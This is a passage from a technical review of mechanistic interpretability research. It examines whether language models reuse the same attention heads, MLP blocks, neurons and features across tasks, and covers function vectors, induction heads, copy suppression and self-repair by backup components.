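A gap of zero means that removing another task's circuit hurts task A as much as removing task A's own circuit. Li and Subramani ran the analysis twice, once with whole components and once with individual neurons inside MLP blocks. The models have 234 to 1,188 components and about 230,000 to 350,000 neurons. The main results use K = 10% and P = 50%.

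| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median Reuse@50 | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| The same gap with mean ablation | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

Circuits made of whole components are consistent but hardly specific, while circuits made of neurons are specific but hardly consistent. The small RelP gap comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points. In the other three models it was between −1.0 and 1.1 points. The ablation method made little difference to the overall pattern.

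The Mary task was an exception among the neuron circuits, since removing its own circuit left accuracy unchanged. The circuits also differed greatly in size. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for the colour questions had about 6,900 neurons and the one for ARC Challenge had about 170. This difference probably inflates the gap for the colour questions and reduces it for ARC Challenge, so the average gap is only a rough measure.

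Circuits can be highly consistent without explaining how the model performs a task. Li and Subramani also followed OLMo-2-1B through about 4 trillion tokens of training. Reuse@95 was highest, at 44 to 67%, during the first 32 billion tokens, when accuracy on addition and the multiple-choice tasks was still near chance. The components that recurred at that stage could not have been carrying out a successful method for those tasks.

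### Limits of the matched control

The EAP-IG circuits consist largely of MLP blocks, which makes the control hard to interpret. In the Gemma models, a typical example circuit contains 20 to 24 of the 26 MLP blocks. A matched control would need as many MLP blocks from outside the circuit, but only two to six are left. The Llama and Qwen circuits also contain more than half of their models' MLP blocks. Li and Subramani do not discuss this shortage. If the control sets used attention heads in place of the missing MLP blocks, they would have done less damage than a true match, and the necessity scores would be too high.

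The RelP circuits in the Gemma models contain at most about half of the MLP blocks, so the control could match them fully. Their necessity was 0.11 and 0.08, compared with 0.47 and 0.63 for the EAP-IG circuits. The two methods choose different components, so the control may not fully explain the difference, but it is a reason not to put much weight on the higher scores.

The specificity gap does not use the control, so this problem does not affect it. But two circuits that each contain most of a model's MLP blocks cannot differ much, and removing either should ruin almost any task. A gap near zero was therefore likely in the Gemma models, whatever the tasks require.

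The same applies to overlap. If two circuits each had 22 components drawn at random from all 234 in Gemma 2 2B, their Jaccard index would be about 0.05. If the components were drawn only from the 26 MLP blocks, it would be about 0.73. The indices measured in the Gemma models ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. All of these are far above the first baseline, but those at the lower end do not exceed the second.

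Overlap also depends heavily on the method used to find the circuits. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23. Circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56 when both came from EAP-IG and about 0.38 when both came from RelP. The choice of method therefore affected which components appeared in a circuit more than the choice of task did, so some of the overlap between tasks must come from each method's bias.

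### Splitting circuits into shared and task-only parts

Two circuits could overlap heavily and still depend mainly on small parts specific to each task. To check this, Li and Subramani split each pair of component circuits into a shared core and the parts unique to each task, then removed each part separately. For this test, they used only components that appeared in every example of a task.

Removing the shared core caused the largest loss on every task except addition. Removing the task-only parts generally hurt performance on other tasks at least as much as on their own, so these were not specific to their tasks. Li and Subramani suspect that the task-only parts are either noise from the attribution method or relevant to the task but insufficient by themselves.

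Addition was a clear exception. Removing the components found only in its circuit reduced the model's accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. This may be partly because the addition circuits in both Llama models contain all 28 MLP blocks, while the circuits for the other tasks leave some out. The components found only in the addition circuit therefore include whole MLP blocks, and removing those can do far more damage than removing a few heads. Even so, the much smaller loss on the other tasks shows that a circuit of whole components can be specific to a task.

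In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. If each circuit had contained the same number of MLP blocks but chosen at random, only three or four would have been in all six, so circuit size does not fully explain the overlap.

The other three were attention heads, and Li and Subramani examined where they attend at the end of the prompt:

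| Head | Attention to the first token | Attention to the body of the prompt | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 10 | 76% | 10% | An attention sink |
| Layer 9, head 21 | 42% | 39% | Attends to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions |
| Layer 15, head 18 | 14% | 74% | Attends to digits in sums, true-or-false values in logic and names in the Mary task |

The head in layer 15 is the most interesting because it attends to the important words in quite different tasks. It could be a general mechanism for retrieving relevant information. But attention shows only where a head gets its information, and Li and Subramani did not test what this head does with that information. They used just 16 prompts per task and did not analyse the 14 MLP blocks.

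### Coarse units or general-purpose machinery

Li and Subramani consider two explanations for the overlap. Whole components may be too coarse a unit to show that two tasks use different features inside the same MLP block. Or training may produce general-purpose operations that many tasks share, in which case the overlap reflects the model rather than a weakness of the method.

The results for neurons support the view that components are too coarse. Each MLP block in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons, so two tasks can use the same block without using the same neurons. At the neuron level, the Jaccard index was at most 0.19 for every pair of tasks except ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, which come from the same benchmark.

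Two things weaken this evidence. First, few neurons recurred even between examples of one task, so low overlap between tasks was to be expected. Second, both attribution methods multiply by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations, so a neuron with the same activation on both prompts scores zero, however much the model depends on it. These methods would miss a contribution like the steady background signal in Yavuz's 12 neurons.

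Li and Subramani tested whether features, each meant to stand for one concept, combine the advantages of both levels. They used trained dictionaries for the residual stream after each layer of Gemma 2 2B. The feature circuits had about a tenth as many units as the neuron circuits but otherwise behaved similarly. Average Reuse@50 was 17% for features and 9% for neurons, compared with at least 91% on every task for components. The specificity gap was 28% of the model's normal accuracy for features and 30% for neurons, while components had no gap. Dictionaries four times as large did not improve consistency on the three tasks tested.

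The Mary task suggests why finer units recur so little. Removing the 256 features common to at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own most important features greatly reduced the probability of the right name. Li and Subramani conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary with the example. The same procedure may therefore operate on different features when the names change, so low consistency at this level does not mean that the model solves each example in a different way. A list of active features cannot show whether the procedure is the same.

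There is also direct evidence that some heads are general and others specialised. Besides the nine universal heads, Zhang and colleagues found seven heads in layers 7 to 10 of GPT-2 small that they classed as specific to the Mary task. Six of them are in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Restoring the directions associated with this group raised the logit difference by 0.67 on the Mary task but did not raise it on any of the other eleven tasks, and lowered it by 0.53 on the colour task. Similarly, inhibition heads slightly hurt the colour task in GPT-2 Medium.

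The group includes two name movers, although the colour task used largely the same mover heads in GPT-2 Medium. The difference may be because GPT-2 small is poor at the colour task. Zhang and colleagues' method also adjusts for the number of parameters in a unit and puts heads and MLP blocks on separate scales. This may be why their universal components are all heads while most of Li and Subramani's are MLP blocks.

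Component lists can also obscure a general mechanism. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studied contextual entrainment, the tendency of language models to reuse words from the prompt. Searches for the responsible heads found different sets for different relations between words. But the sets repeatedly had heads in common that worked across relations, and the type of relation mainly adjusted their effect.

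Both explanations can be true. Much of the overlap in MLP blocks probably comes from their size, while the early heads in GPT-2 small and the head in layer 15 of Llama-3.2-3B are better candidates for general-purpose components. Under either explanation, we can't infer that two tasks use the same algorithm just because their circuits contain the same MLP blocks.

### The same components with different connections

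Li and Subramani treat a circuit as a set of components and include all relevant connections between them. A model can use the same components for two tasks but connect them differently. For example, inhibition heads direct the mover heads in the Mary task, while content gatherers direct them in the colour task.

Comparing circuits by their connections instead of their components removes some generic overlap. In Hanna and colleagues' study of nine tasks in GPT-2 small, every pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of about 0.25 or more for components, but often only 0.05 to 0.15 for connections. Closely related tasks, such as different versions of the greater-than task, still shared about 0.4 of their connections. The circuits for naming a category and naming a capital's country looked similar when compared by components, but not by connections.

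Connections can be generic too. Finding the link from the input to the first MLP block in two circuits, for example, is almost uninformative.

Different connections do not prove a different mechanism either, as the 75 copying circuits in the Pythia models showed. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two cues. One cue required the model to copy from the prompt, and the other required it to ignore the prompt and recall a memorised pairing. In six of the trained models, direct ablations confirmed that copying and recall relied on different groups of components, and the tests found differences in both the structure and the function of the circuits. This makes it more likely that the Pythia circuits performed the same computation.

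Finding one circuit that works on two tasks is much weaker evidence. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit for arithmetic scored −0.17 on a second task, and that task's circuit scored only 0.12 on arithmetic. Yet a search using a mixture of both kinds of prompt returned a single circuit that performed each task about as well as the separate circuits did. Across the pairs of tasks in the study, 88 to 99% of the mixed circuit's connections came from one or both of the separate circuits, so the search had largely merged two mechanisms into one circuit.

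### What a reuse claim must subtract

The simplest correction is to remove the components that also appear in circuits for unrelated tasks, then measure the overlap again. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit shares an average of 26 components with the circuit for each other task, a Jaccard index of about 29%. Seventeen of these components are in all six circuits. Removing them leaves an average of 9 shared components and lowers the index to about 13%.

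The overlap between the Mary and colour circuits holds up much better. At most 7 of their 25 shared heads can also be in the greater-than or capitals circuits, and removing those 7 would lower the Jaccard index from 78% to no less than 72%. The check is limited because it uses only two unrelated tasks and the Mary and colour searches left out MLP blocks. With more unrelated tasks, more of the shared heads might turn out to be generic.

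Cross-ablation results need a similar correction. Suppose removing the components shared by two tasks lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points on each of them and by 35 points on unrelated tasks. Only the 5-point difference supports a link between the two tasks. The removed set also has to be small enough that the model still works, because if every task fails, the comparison is uninformative.

Subtraction can also discard a real mechanism. If a model uses one copying operation in every task, the components that carry it out will look generic, and subtraction will remove them all. This is appropriate for testing whether two particular tasks are related. To argue that the model has a general copying operation, a researcher should keep those components and show that they copy in each task. For example, the evidence that one head in GPT-2 small suppresses repeated words in general comes from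 experiments on what the head does, not from the number of circuits that include it.

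## Whether a shared component does the same work

To claim functional reuse, a researcher needs evidence of what a component does in each task. Five kinds of test can provide this evidence, but each leaves some questions unanswered even when the results for two tasks match.

| Test | What the researcher compares | What could still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | Which tokens the head attends to in each task | What it copies from those tokens |
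| Output direction | The direction of the vector it writes | How later components use that vector |
| Downstream effect | How later components and the answer respond when its output changes | The operation that produced the output |
| Interchange | Whether its activation from one task works in the other | Information in the activation that the second task ignores |
| Untried intervention | Whether an account fixed on one task predicts a new experiment on another | Its behaviour outside the conditions of the experiment |

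A mismatch between directions can also mislead, because a mover head that copies "Mary" in one task and "blue" in another performs the same operation but writes different vectors. Comparing directions makes sense only when the head should write the same thing in both tasks, as in Pandey's comparison of judgements about facts and opinions. The same operation can also have different effects on the answer. The copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small hurts performance in the Mary task by lowering the logit of the right name, but after "All's fair in love and" it helps by lowering the logit of a wrong word.

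Interchange is a more demanding test, because the second task has to make use of the transplanted activation. But it can still succeed through a pathway the model does not normally use. Predicting the result of an untried intervention is the hardest test to pass by accident, because the researcher cannot adjust the account after seeing the result. The repair experiment in GPT-2 Medium used this test, applying an account of the Mary task to predict how the mover heads would respond to a new intervention in the colours task.

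### The same facts under two instructions

Mohapatra and Bassett compared the same heads on prompts that differed only in the question. Each prompt stated whether each of three connections between points with made-up names (A→B, B→C and A→C) was present or absent. One question was whether A→B and B→C were both present, which would form a path from A to C. The other was whether the direct connection A→C was present. The study covered five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters: Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Falcon-H1.

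In each model they followed three heads, here called H1, H2 and H3 in order of depth, and one later point in the residual stream. They defined the influence of site i on a later site j as

influence = (zⱼ⁺ − zⱼ⁻) / (2δ)

To measure it, they shifted the output of site i up and down by δ = 2 standard deviations, along a direction that separates its activations under the two questions. The values zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ are the resulting positions of site j along its own such direction, also in standard deviations. Importance is a separate quantity:

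importance = m − mᵢ

Here m is the logit difference, and mᵢ is its value after mean ablation of site i. A head can therefore be equally important for two questions while affecting different later components.

Influence changed with the question. In the smaller Falcon model, H1's influence on H3 rose from 0.011 to 0.024, and its influence on H2 went from −0.015 to 0.001. These effects are small. An influence of 0.024 means that a shift of one standard deviation in H1 moves H3 by about a fortieth of a standard deviation.

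Mohapatra and Bassett also report that the pattern of influence changed more than the pattern of importance. They treated each set of values as a vector and measured the angle between its directions under the two questions. The influence vector rotated more in all four models. But the residual-stream point accounted for at least 97.8% of the squared length of the importance vector, which limited how far that vector could rotate. When they used only the three heads, influence rotated more in two of the four models, and none of the differences was statistically clear. The influence vector for the heads rotated by 31° in Qwen but 0.5° in Gemma, so the evidence that connections between heads change with the task is uneven.

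Their second experiment gave much larger effects. They used two simpler questions: whether A→B was present (fact 1) and whether B→C was present (fact 2). They calculated the average difference between the model's activations under the two questions and added it at layer 12, leaving the written question unchanged. Gemma and Qwen then answered the other question in all 512 prompts where the two answers differed. Random changes of the same size changed no answers.

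The researchers changed one fact at a time and measured the average squared change in a head's output to find out which facts the head responded to. The table gives the results when the written question was about fact 1.

| Head | Response to fact 1, before and after the edit | Response to fact 2, before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, H2 | 81.6 → 8.4 | 6.5 → 83.5 |
| Gemma, H3 | 16.4 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 16.7 |
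| Qwen, H2 | 23.4 → 2.9 | 3.8 → 22.7 |
| Qwen, H3 | 63.4 → 2.1 | 1.6 → 66.3 |

Mohapatra and Bassett conclude that a shared component can change both the facts it responds to and its influence on later computation. Their results also fit a more unified description, in which the heads perform one operation on different inputs, which would make this a case of functional reuse. The responses to the two facts almost exactly trade places, as they would if each head always passed on the fact that the question is about and the edit changed which fact that was.

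The operation does not seem specific to these heads. Across all heads in the last third of the layers after the edit, the median score for switching from one fact to the other was 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen, out of a maximum of 1. Restoring H2 or H3 to its original output undid only 0.6 to 1.6% of the edit's effect on the answer. The edit probably changed information in the residual stream that most later heads then read.

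The last experiment tested whether knowing the current task helps to predict how one head affects another. For each prompt, Mohapatra and Bassett shifted H2 along two directions associated with the facts and recorded the response of H3. From these measurements they built a response map,

M = ½ × Σₖ (bₖ aₖᵀ / ‖aₖ‖²)

where aₖ is the change in H2's output along direction k and bₖ is the resulting change in H3's. Multiplying M by any new change in H2 gives a predicted change in H3. They built one map before the edit and one after it. Then they replaced H2's output with its value from a prompt in which one fact was different, and compared two predictions of what H3 would do. One used the map for the model's current state and the other used the average of the two maps.

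| Mean squared error | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting no change in H3 | 0.041 | 0.124 |
| Average of the two maps | 0.016 | 0.105 |
| Map for the current state | 0.007 | 0.100 |

The map for the current state had 53.6% less error than the average map in Gemma, but only 5.0% less in Qwen. In Qwen, even the better map had 81% as much error as predicting no change, so a linear map describes that connection poorly. Each map also came from the same prompt as the response it predicted, so it could not show whether the relationship between the heads holds across prompts, which a claim of reuse requires.

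An experiment with further-trained versions of Gemma and Qwen tested the link more directly. The models had to say whether two connections were both present, so either one could affect the answer only if the other was present. When the targeted fact could affect the answer, the same shift in H2 produced a larger mean squared response in H3 than when it could not, 1.40 times as large in Gemma and 1.53 times in Qwen. After an adjustment for random shifts, the effect in Gemma held for only one of the two connections.

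Mohapatra and Bassett compare their results with the brain, where the same regions take part in different tasks but the relationships between those regions' activity vary. This comparison motivated the study, but Mohapatra and Bassett did not test it with brain data.

### Function vectors

In-context learning is a model's ability to infer a task from examples in its prompt. For example, a model given "hot: cold, big: small, clean:" can answer "dirty". In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for attention heads that carry information about which task the examples demonstrate.

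For each task, "Function Vectors in Large Language Models" averages each attention head's output over prompts with correct examples. It then shuffles the answers in the examples, which obscures the task, and inserts one head's average output at a time to measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, it keeps the 10 heads with the largest average effect across tasks. A task's function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs for that task.

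Adding the vector to GPT-J's residual stream raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% when the prompt contained no examples. These figures cover only questions the model could answer when given examples. With 20 other prompt templates, the vectors raised average accuracy without examples from 6% to 40%. In sentences beginning 'The word "x" means', the antonym vector made the model produce an antonym 55% of the time, up from 1.5%.

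This is good evidence that the ten heads together carry a description of the task that the model can use elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about any one head, because the vector is a sum of their outputs. Todd and colleagues also chose the heads by their average effect across tasks, so some of them may contribute little to a particular task.

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested whether function vectors stay the same when the prompt format changes. They tested seven concepts, such as antonyms and plurals, in four models, using open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. A concept's function vector from open-ended prompts was nearly orthogonal to its function vector from multiple-choice prompts.

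In Llama-3.1-70B, three heads were among the ten most important for all three formats, but even they wrote nearly orthogonal vectors for the same concept in open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Differences in which heads mattered therefore don't fully explain why the vectors differed between formats.

The vectors carried information about format. Opiełka and colleagues added antonym vectors to a prompt that mixed antonyms with translations into French and ended with "salty". The vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French prompts raised the probability of the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and the vector from multiple-choice prompts raised that of an opening bracket by 53 points.

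Opiełka and colleagues found more support for reuse when they patched head activations from prompts in one format into corrupted prompts in another. Activations from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right answer by up to 0.23 in English open-ended prompts and 0.12 in French ones. In the other direction, the largest effects were only 0.02 and 0.01. The heads with the largest effects were often the same as before, and head 18 in layer 31 was among the top five for every pair of formats. Part of the heads' output must therefore be useful across formats, even though the full vectors point in different directions.

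A large format signal could hide this common part. Within one type of question, the function vectors had an average cosine of 0.90, although they came from several concepts. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compared vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts across prompt formats. Changing the format rotated the vectors in largely the same way for every concept. Ten directions accounted for 71 to 75% of the change, compared with the 0.2 to 0.3% expected from an even spread over all directions. These were not function vectors, but the result suggests that subtracting each format's average vector before calculating the cosine would improve the comparison of function vectors.

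Opiełka and colleagues also searched for heads whose outputs were similar for the same concept regardless of format. These heads were in similar layers to the function-vector heads, but the top five of each kind did not overlap in any of the four models. Patching did not identify the format-independent heads as causes of the model's answers. The sum of their outputs could still strengthen a concept already present in the prompt, raising "sweet" by 35 to 54 points in the "salty" example. A head can therefore write the same direction in every format without being one of the heads that normally produce the behaviour.

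Models also seem to use partly different heads for examples and instructions. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from written instructions as well as from examples. The two sets of top 20 heads had only 4 heads in common in Llama-3.1-8B and 7 in Llama-3.2-3B, although this is still at least ten times the overlap expected by chance. They then chose heads using one kind of prompt and took those heads' activations from the other kind. Accuracy fell in every case, but usually less when the heads were chosen with instructions and the activations came from examples than the other way around. This asymmetry would be hard to explain if the model used one common mechanism for both kinds of prompt.

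Attention heads that help carry a task can also work against the right answer. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Han-yu Wang (2026) gave three Pythia models examples that followed a hidden rule about pairs of digits, such as answering A if their sum exceeds 7 and B otherwise. Wang then changed the rule while keeping the final pair fixed, which separated the relevant heads into writers, which supported the right label, and cancellers, which suppressed it.

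These roles predicted results on 500 new prompts for each combination of model and rule family. Setting the cancellers to zero raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations, and setting the writers to zero lowered it in all six. With mean ablation, however, removing the writers raised accuracy for one of the two rule families. The models can also barely do the task in which the components have these roles, as they were right only 55 to 61% of the time before any intervention.

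The groups kept their roles when Wang moved them from one rule family to the other, but not always in tasks with a different format. In Pythia-410M, removing a group of six cancellers lowered the logit of the correct antonym by 1.56, so the group supported the answer in the antonym task. The same group still suppressed the answer when the task was to name capitals. A group of three cancellers from the other rule family had almost no effect on antonyms. All three also belong to the group of six, so the change of role must depend on the other three heads, either alone or in combination with the shared three.

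Wang's results also show why attention alone is a poor guide to what a component does. The cancellers attended more than the writers did to the commas and spaces between the items. Yet for 20 of the 27 canceller assignments, most of the effect came from the examples and the final question.

### One role across all text

The claim that a head has the same role in everything the model reads is stronger than the claim that two tasks reuse it. Induction heads are the best-known candidates for such a role. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) measured how much a model learns from context as the drop in its prediction error between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. In small models, this drop appeared during training at the same time as induction heads, and removing the heads made it smaller.

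Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. They gave each head an induction score, based on how strongly it attended to the expected continuation in repeated sequences of random tokens, and a function-vector score, based on the method of Todd and colleagues. They then took the top 2% of heads by each score. The two sets did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the others. The scores were still related. In most models, function-vector heads were around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, and induction heads ranked similarly by function-vector score.

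This relationship had confounded earlier experiments. Removing the top induction heads reduced accuracy on tasks defined by examples, which seemed to show that induction was responsible. But in models with more than a billion parameters, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads that were not also top function-vector heads reduced accuracy little more than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy when Yin and Steinhardt kept the top induction heads.

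On the older measure, however, removing induction heads reduced the gain from a longer context more than removing function-vector heads did in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as the models grew. Induction heads may therefore be general in that they help with ordinary long texts, without being the main mechanism for learning a task from examples.

Other studies find a larger role for induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set all the induction heads in three Qwen models to zero. The two smaller models then predicted artificial token sequences no better than chance, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. These sequences depend heavily on repeated patterns, so induction is more useful for predicting them than for Yin and Steinhardt's tasks.

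*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) used a more precise intervention in Llama-3-8B, leaving the heads in place and blocking only their attention to the tokens that an induction head should attend to. Blocking this pattern in 1% of the induction heads hurt performance about as much as removing those heads. The pattern therefore matters, but it does not identify the heads' function. Todd and colleagues found that function-vector heads also attend mainly to the answers in the examples, much as induction heads would, so blocking that attention could disable either function.

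A head's role can also change as a model trains. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. They found no heads that changed in the opposite direction. They favor the explanation that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn the function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may perform both functions, and their induction scores fall because their attention is divided. But removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still harms performance, which counts against this alternative because those heads do not seem to need induction.

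McDougall and colleagues' study of copy suppression is the most complete account of a single head. They tested both halves of their description on the weights of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. First, if the head attends to a token, it should lower that token's logit. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. Second, if the model is about to predict a token, the head should attend to an earlier occurrence of it. In an idealised test with one token on each side, the matching token received the most attention for 95.7% of the vocabulary.

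To find that this operation reproduces 76.9% of the head's effect, they restricted the head in two ways. It could read only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model considered most likely to come next, and it could only lower the logits of those tokens. They measured the share of its effect that this explains as

share explained = 1 − D(restricted) / D(removed)

where D is the average difference between the altered model's predictions and the original ones (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), on ordinary web text. The restriction on reading alone preserved 95.2% of the head's effect and the restriction on writing alone preserved 81.1%. In the 1% of cases where removing the head mattered most, the two together preserved 88.1%.

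This measures only the head's direct effect on the output, which accounted for most of its effect on prediction error. The description also does not specify exactly when the head is active or how strongly. Even so, no other evidence for a general role covers as wide a range of text in as much detail.

Most heads probably don't have a single role. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention layers. For each of the 144 heads, they inspected the ten features it contributed to most. They estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. The estimate depends on human judgement of which roles are unrelated, and ten features may not represent everything a head does.

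Estimates of how many roles an attention head has vary widely with the definition of a role. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) set aside attention sinks and sorted the remaining attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B into categories such as attending to the previous token. For the median head, the largest category held less than a quarter of that attention. By contrast, *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025) defined eight broad functions in a model that processes images and text, and only 18% of the heads with any of these functions had more than one. A head that always copies names would have one role if roles are defined by function, but it might have several if they are defined by where the head attends, because names can occur anywhere in a text.

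If most heads have several roles, finding the same head in the circuits for two tasks is weaker evidence that it does the same work in both. A head with five roles can be important to each task through a different role.

### Descriptions loose enough to fit anything

A sceptic could object that any two roles count as the same if the description is vague enough. For example, a head that copies a name and one that recalls a capital city both "retrieve relevant information". Kitcher's demand for stringent patterns was meant to solve this problem, and researchers can apply the same demand to heads by asking how much a description rules out.

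Copy suppression does well by this standard. The restricted head could read from only one in twenty earlier tokens, and for each of those it could write only in the negative direction along one of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. Preserving 76.9% of the effect under these limits is impressive. The description "the head affects the next word" would preserve 100%, but only because it allows any behaviour. Researchers should therefore report how much behaviour a description allows as well as how much of the effect it explains.

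A precise description can also be written as a rule that a computer applies, so that exceptions can be identified. Kissane and colleagues did this for a feature in a small two-layer model. The feature is meant to predict "board" when a word that "board" followed earlier in the text appears again, such as "black" in a text that contained "blackboard". When the feature was strongly active, the rule nearly always applied. In a million tokens, they found 68 cases where the rule applied but the feature was inactive. They checked each one and found that a different continuation was often more likely.

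The heads in Mohapatra and Bassett's experiment are a harder case. The description "H3 responds to fact 1" is precise, but it no longer holds after the edit. "H3 responds to whichever fact the question asks about" holds in both conditions, and it is testable because it would have been wrong if the head had kept responding to fact 1. However, it also fits most of the other late heads, so it is a poor description of what H3 in particular contributes. Testing a description on heads that are not supposed to have the role would reveal this problem.

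Researchers also have to fix the wording of their description before the second task. If a researcher describes a head as copying names, finds that it also copies colours, and then changes the description to "copies words", the colour task does not confirm the new description. A third task could confirm it if the researcher says in advance which word the head should copy and what would count as failure.

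Descriptions can also be too narrow, making one operation look like two. Earlier studies had named some heads "negative name movers" and others "anti-induction heads", after the tasks in which they appeared to oppose the right answer. McDougall and colleagues explained both as cases of copy suppression.

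## Backup components and self-repair

Ablation measures a component's importance correctly only if the rest of the model behaves as before, and often it doesn't. In self-repair, other components change their output after an ablation and restore part of the lost behaviour. A researcher comparing two tasks can then miss a component that both use, or report a component as shared when only one task uses it.

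### How a model recovers from ablation

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair in the Mary circuit. They removed all three name movers, the heads that copy "Mary" to the output, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated their path patching on the model without these heads, they found other heads acting directly on the logits. They called the eight with the largest effects backup name movers.

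Before the ablation, four of these heads already behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and the other two mainly copied "John".

A faithfulness test does not reveal backups. Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers, and its logit difference was within about 0.1 of the full model's. The gap became large only when the researchers removed the same heads from both. The full model then did much better because it still had its backups.

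Wang and colleagues guessed that backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers while a model recalled facts and found that another layer partly compensated, which they named the Hydra effect. This happened in models trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause. They also found that late MLP blocks tend to lower the logit of the model's top prediction.

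Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in ordinary text. In models from Pythia-160m to Llama-7B, they replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output on other text, and examined the 2% of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. Self-repair was common but usually incomplete. It varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes the model recovered more than it had lost.

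Rushing and Nanda identified two causes of self-repair, neither of which requires a spare copy of the removed head. One is normalisation. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the final residual-stream vector by a measure of its size. Removing a head's output tends to shrink the vector, and dividing by a smaller number enlarges every other contribution. If the size falls by 5%, the remaining contributions grow by about 5%, including those that favour the right answer.

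The other cause is a small set of late neurons that partly erase what an earlier head writes. If a head adds 1.0 to the answer's logit and the neurons then subtract 0.4, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.6, because the neurons no longer have anything to erase. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

### Two errors in comparing tasks

This example, with invented numbers, shows how self-repair distorts a comparison. Two components, P and B, can both copy a word to the output. In task 1, P adds 2 to the logit difference and B adds 1. In task 2, P adds 2 and B adds nothing, but if P is removed, B adds 1.8.

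| Intervention | Loss in task 1 | Loss in task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove P | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Remove B | 1.0 | 0 |
| Remove B from a model that already lacks P | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Remove P while holding B at its normal output | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The intact model uses P in both tasks and B only in task 1, so the correct Jaccard index is 50%. Suppose a researcher removes one component at a time and counts it as important if the resulting loss is at least 0.5. The task 1 circuit then contains P and B, and the task 2 circuit contains neither. P has the same function in both tasks, but it looks absent from task 2 because B compensates when P is removed.

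A more careful researcher might search again with P removed, as Wang and colleagues did with the name movers. This adds B to the circuit for task 2. B now appears in both circuits and P in only one, the reverse of how the intact model uses them. The Jaccard index is 50%, which is correct, but the shared component it counts is B when it should be P.

Whether B is shared depends on what "shared" means. B can do the job in task 2, which is evidence that the model has a spare mechanism there, but not that the model normally uses B for both tasks.

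Hidden components also make a failure to recur weaker evidence against a real mechanism. In the earlier odds calculation, such a failure divided the odds of a real mechanism by 4.75. If backups hid half of the real recurrences, the probability of observing one would drop from 0.8 to 0.4, and a failure would divide the odds by only 1.6.

Backup heads cannot explain every missing overlap, however. Merullo and colleagues found the heads that act directly on the logits by using path patching, which holds the other attention heads at their normal outputs. Backup heads therefore could not have hidden an overlap between the two top-ten lists of these heads in GPT-2 XL.

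### Searching for backups in a damaged model

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) developed a systematic way to find backups. In its version of the Mary task, removing GPT-2 small's three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

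Their method measures how much more a head matters once a chosen set of components S is gone. For a candidate head u,

score(u) = E(removing u when S is absent) − E(removing u when S is present)

Here E is the size of the resulting change in the model's predictions. If the removal changes the logit of token t by vₜ, and the intact model gives that token probability pₜ, then

E = average over prompts of Σₜ pₜ (vₜ − v̄)²

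where v̄ is the average change, weighted by the same probabilities. The researcher does not need to know the right answer to calculate this. A generic head that matters just as much before and after the removal of S scores zero, however important it is.

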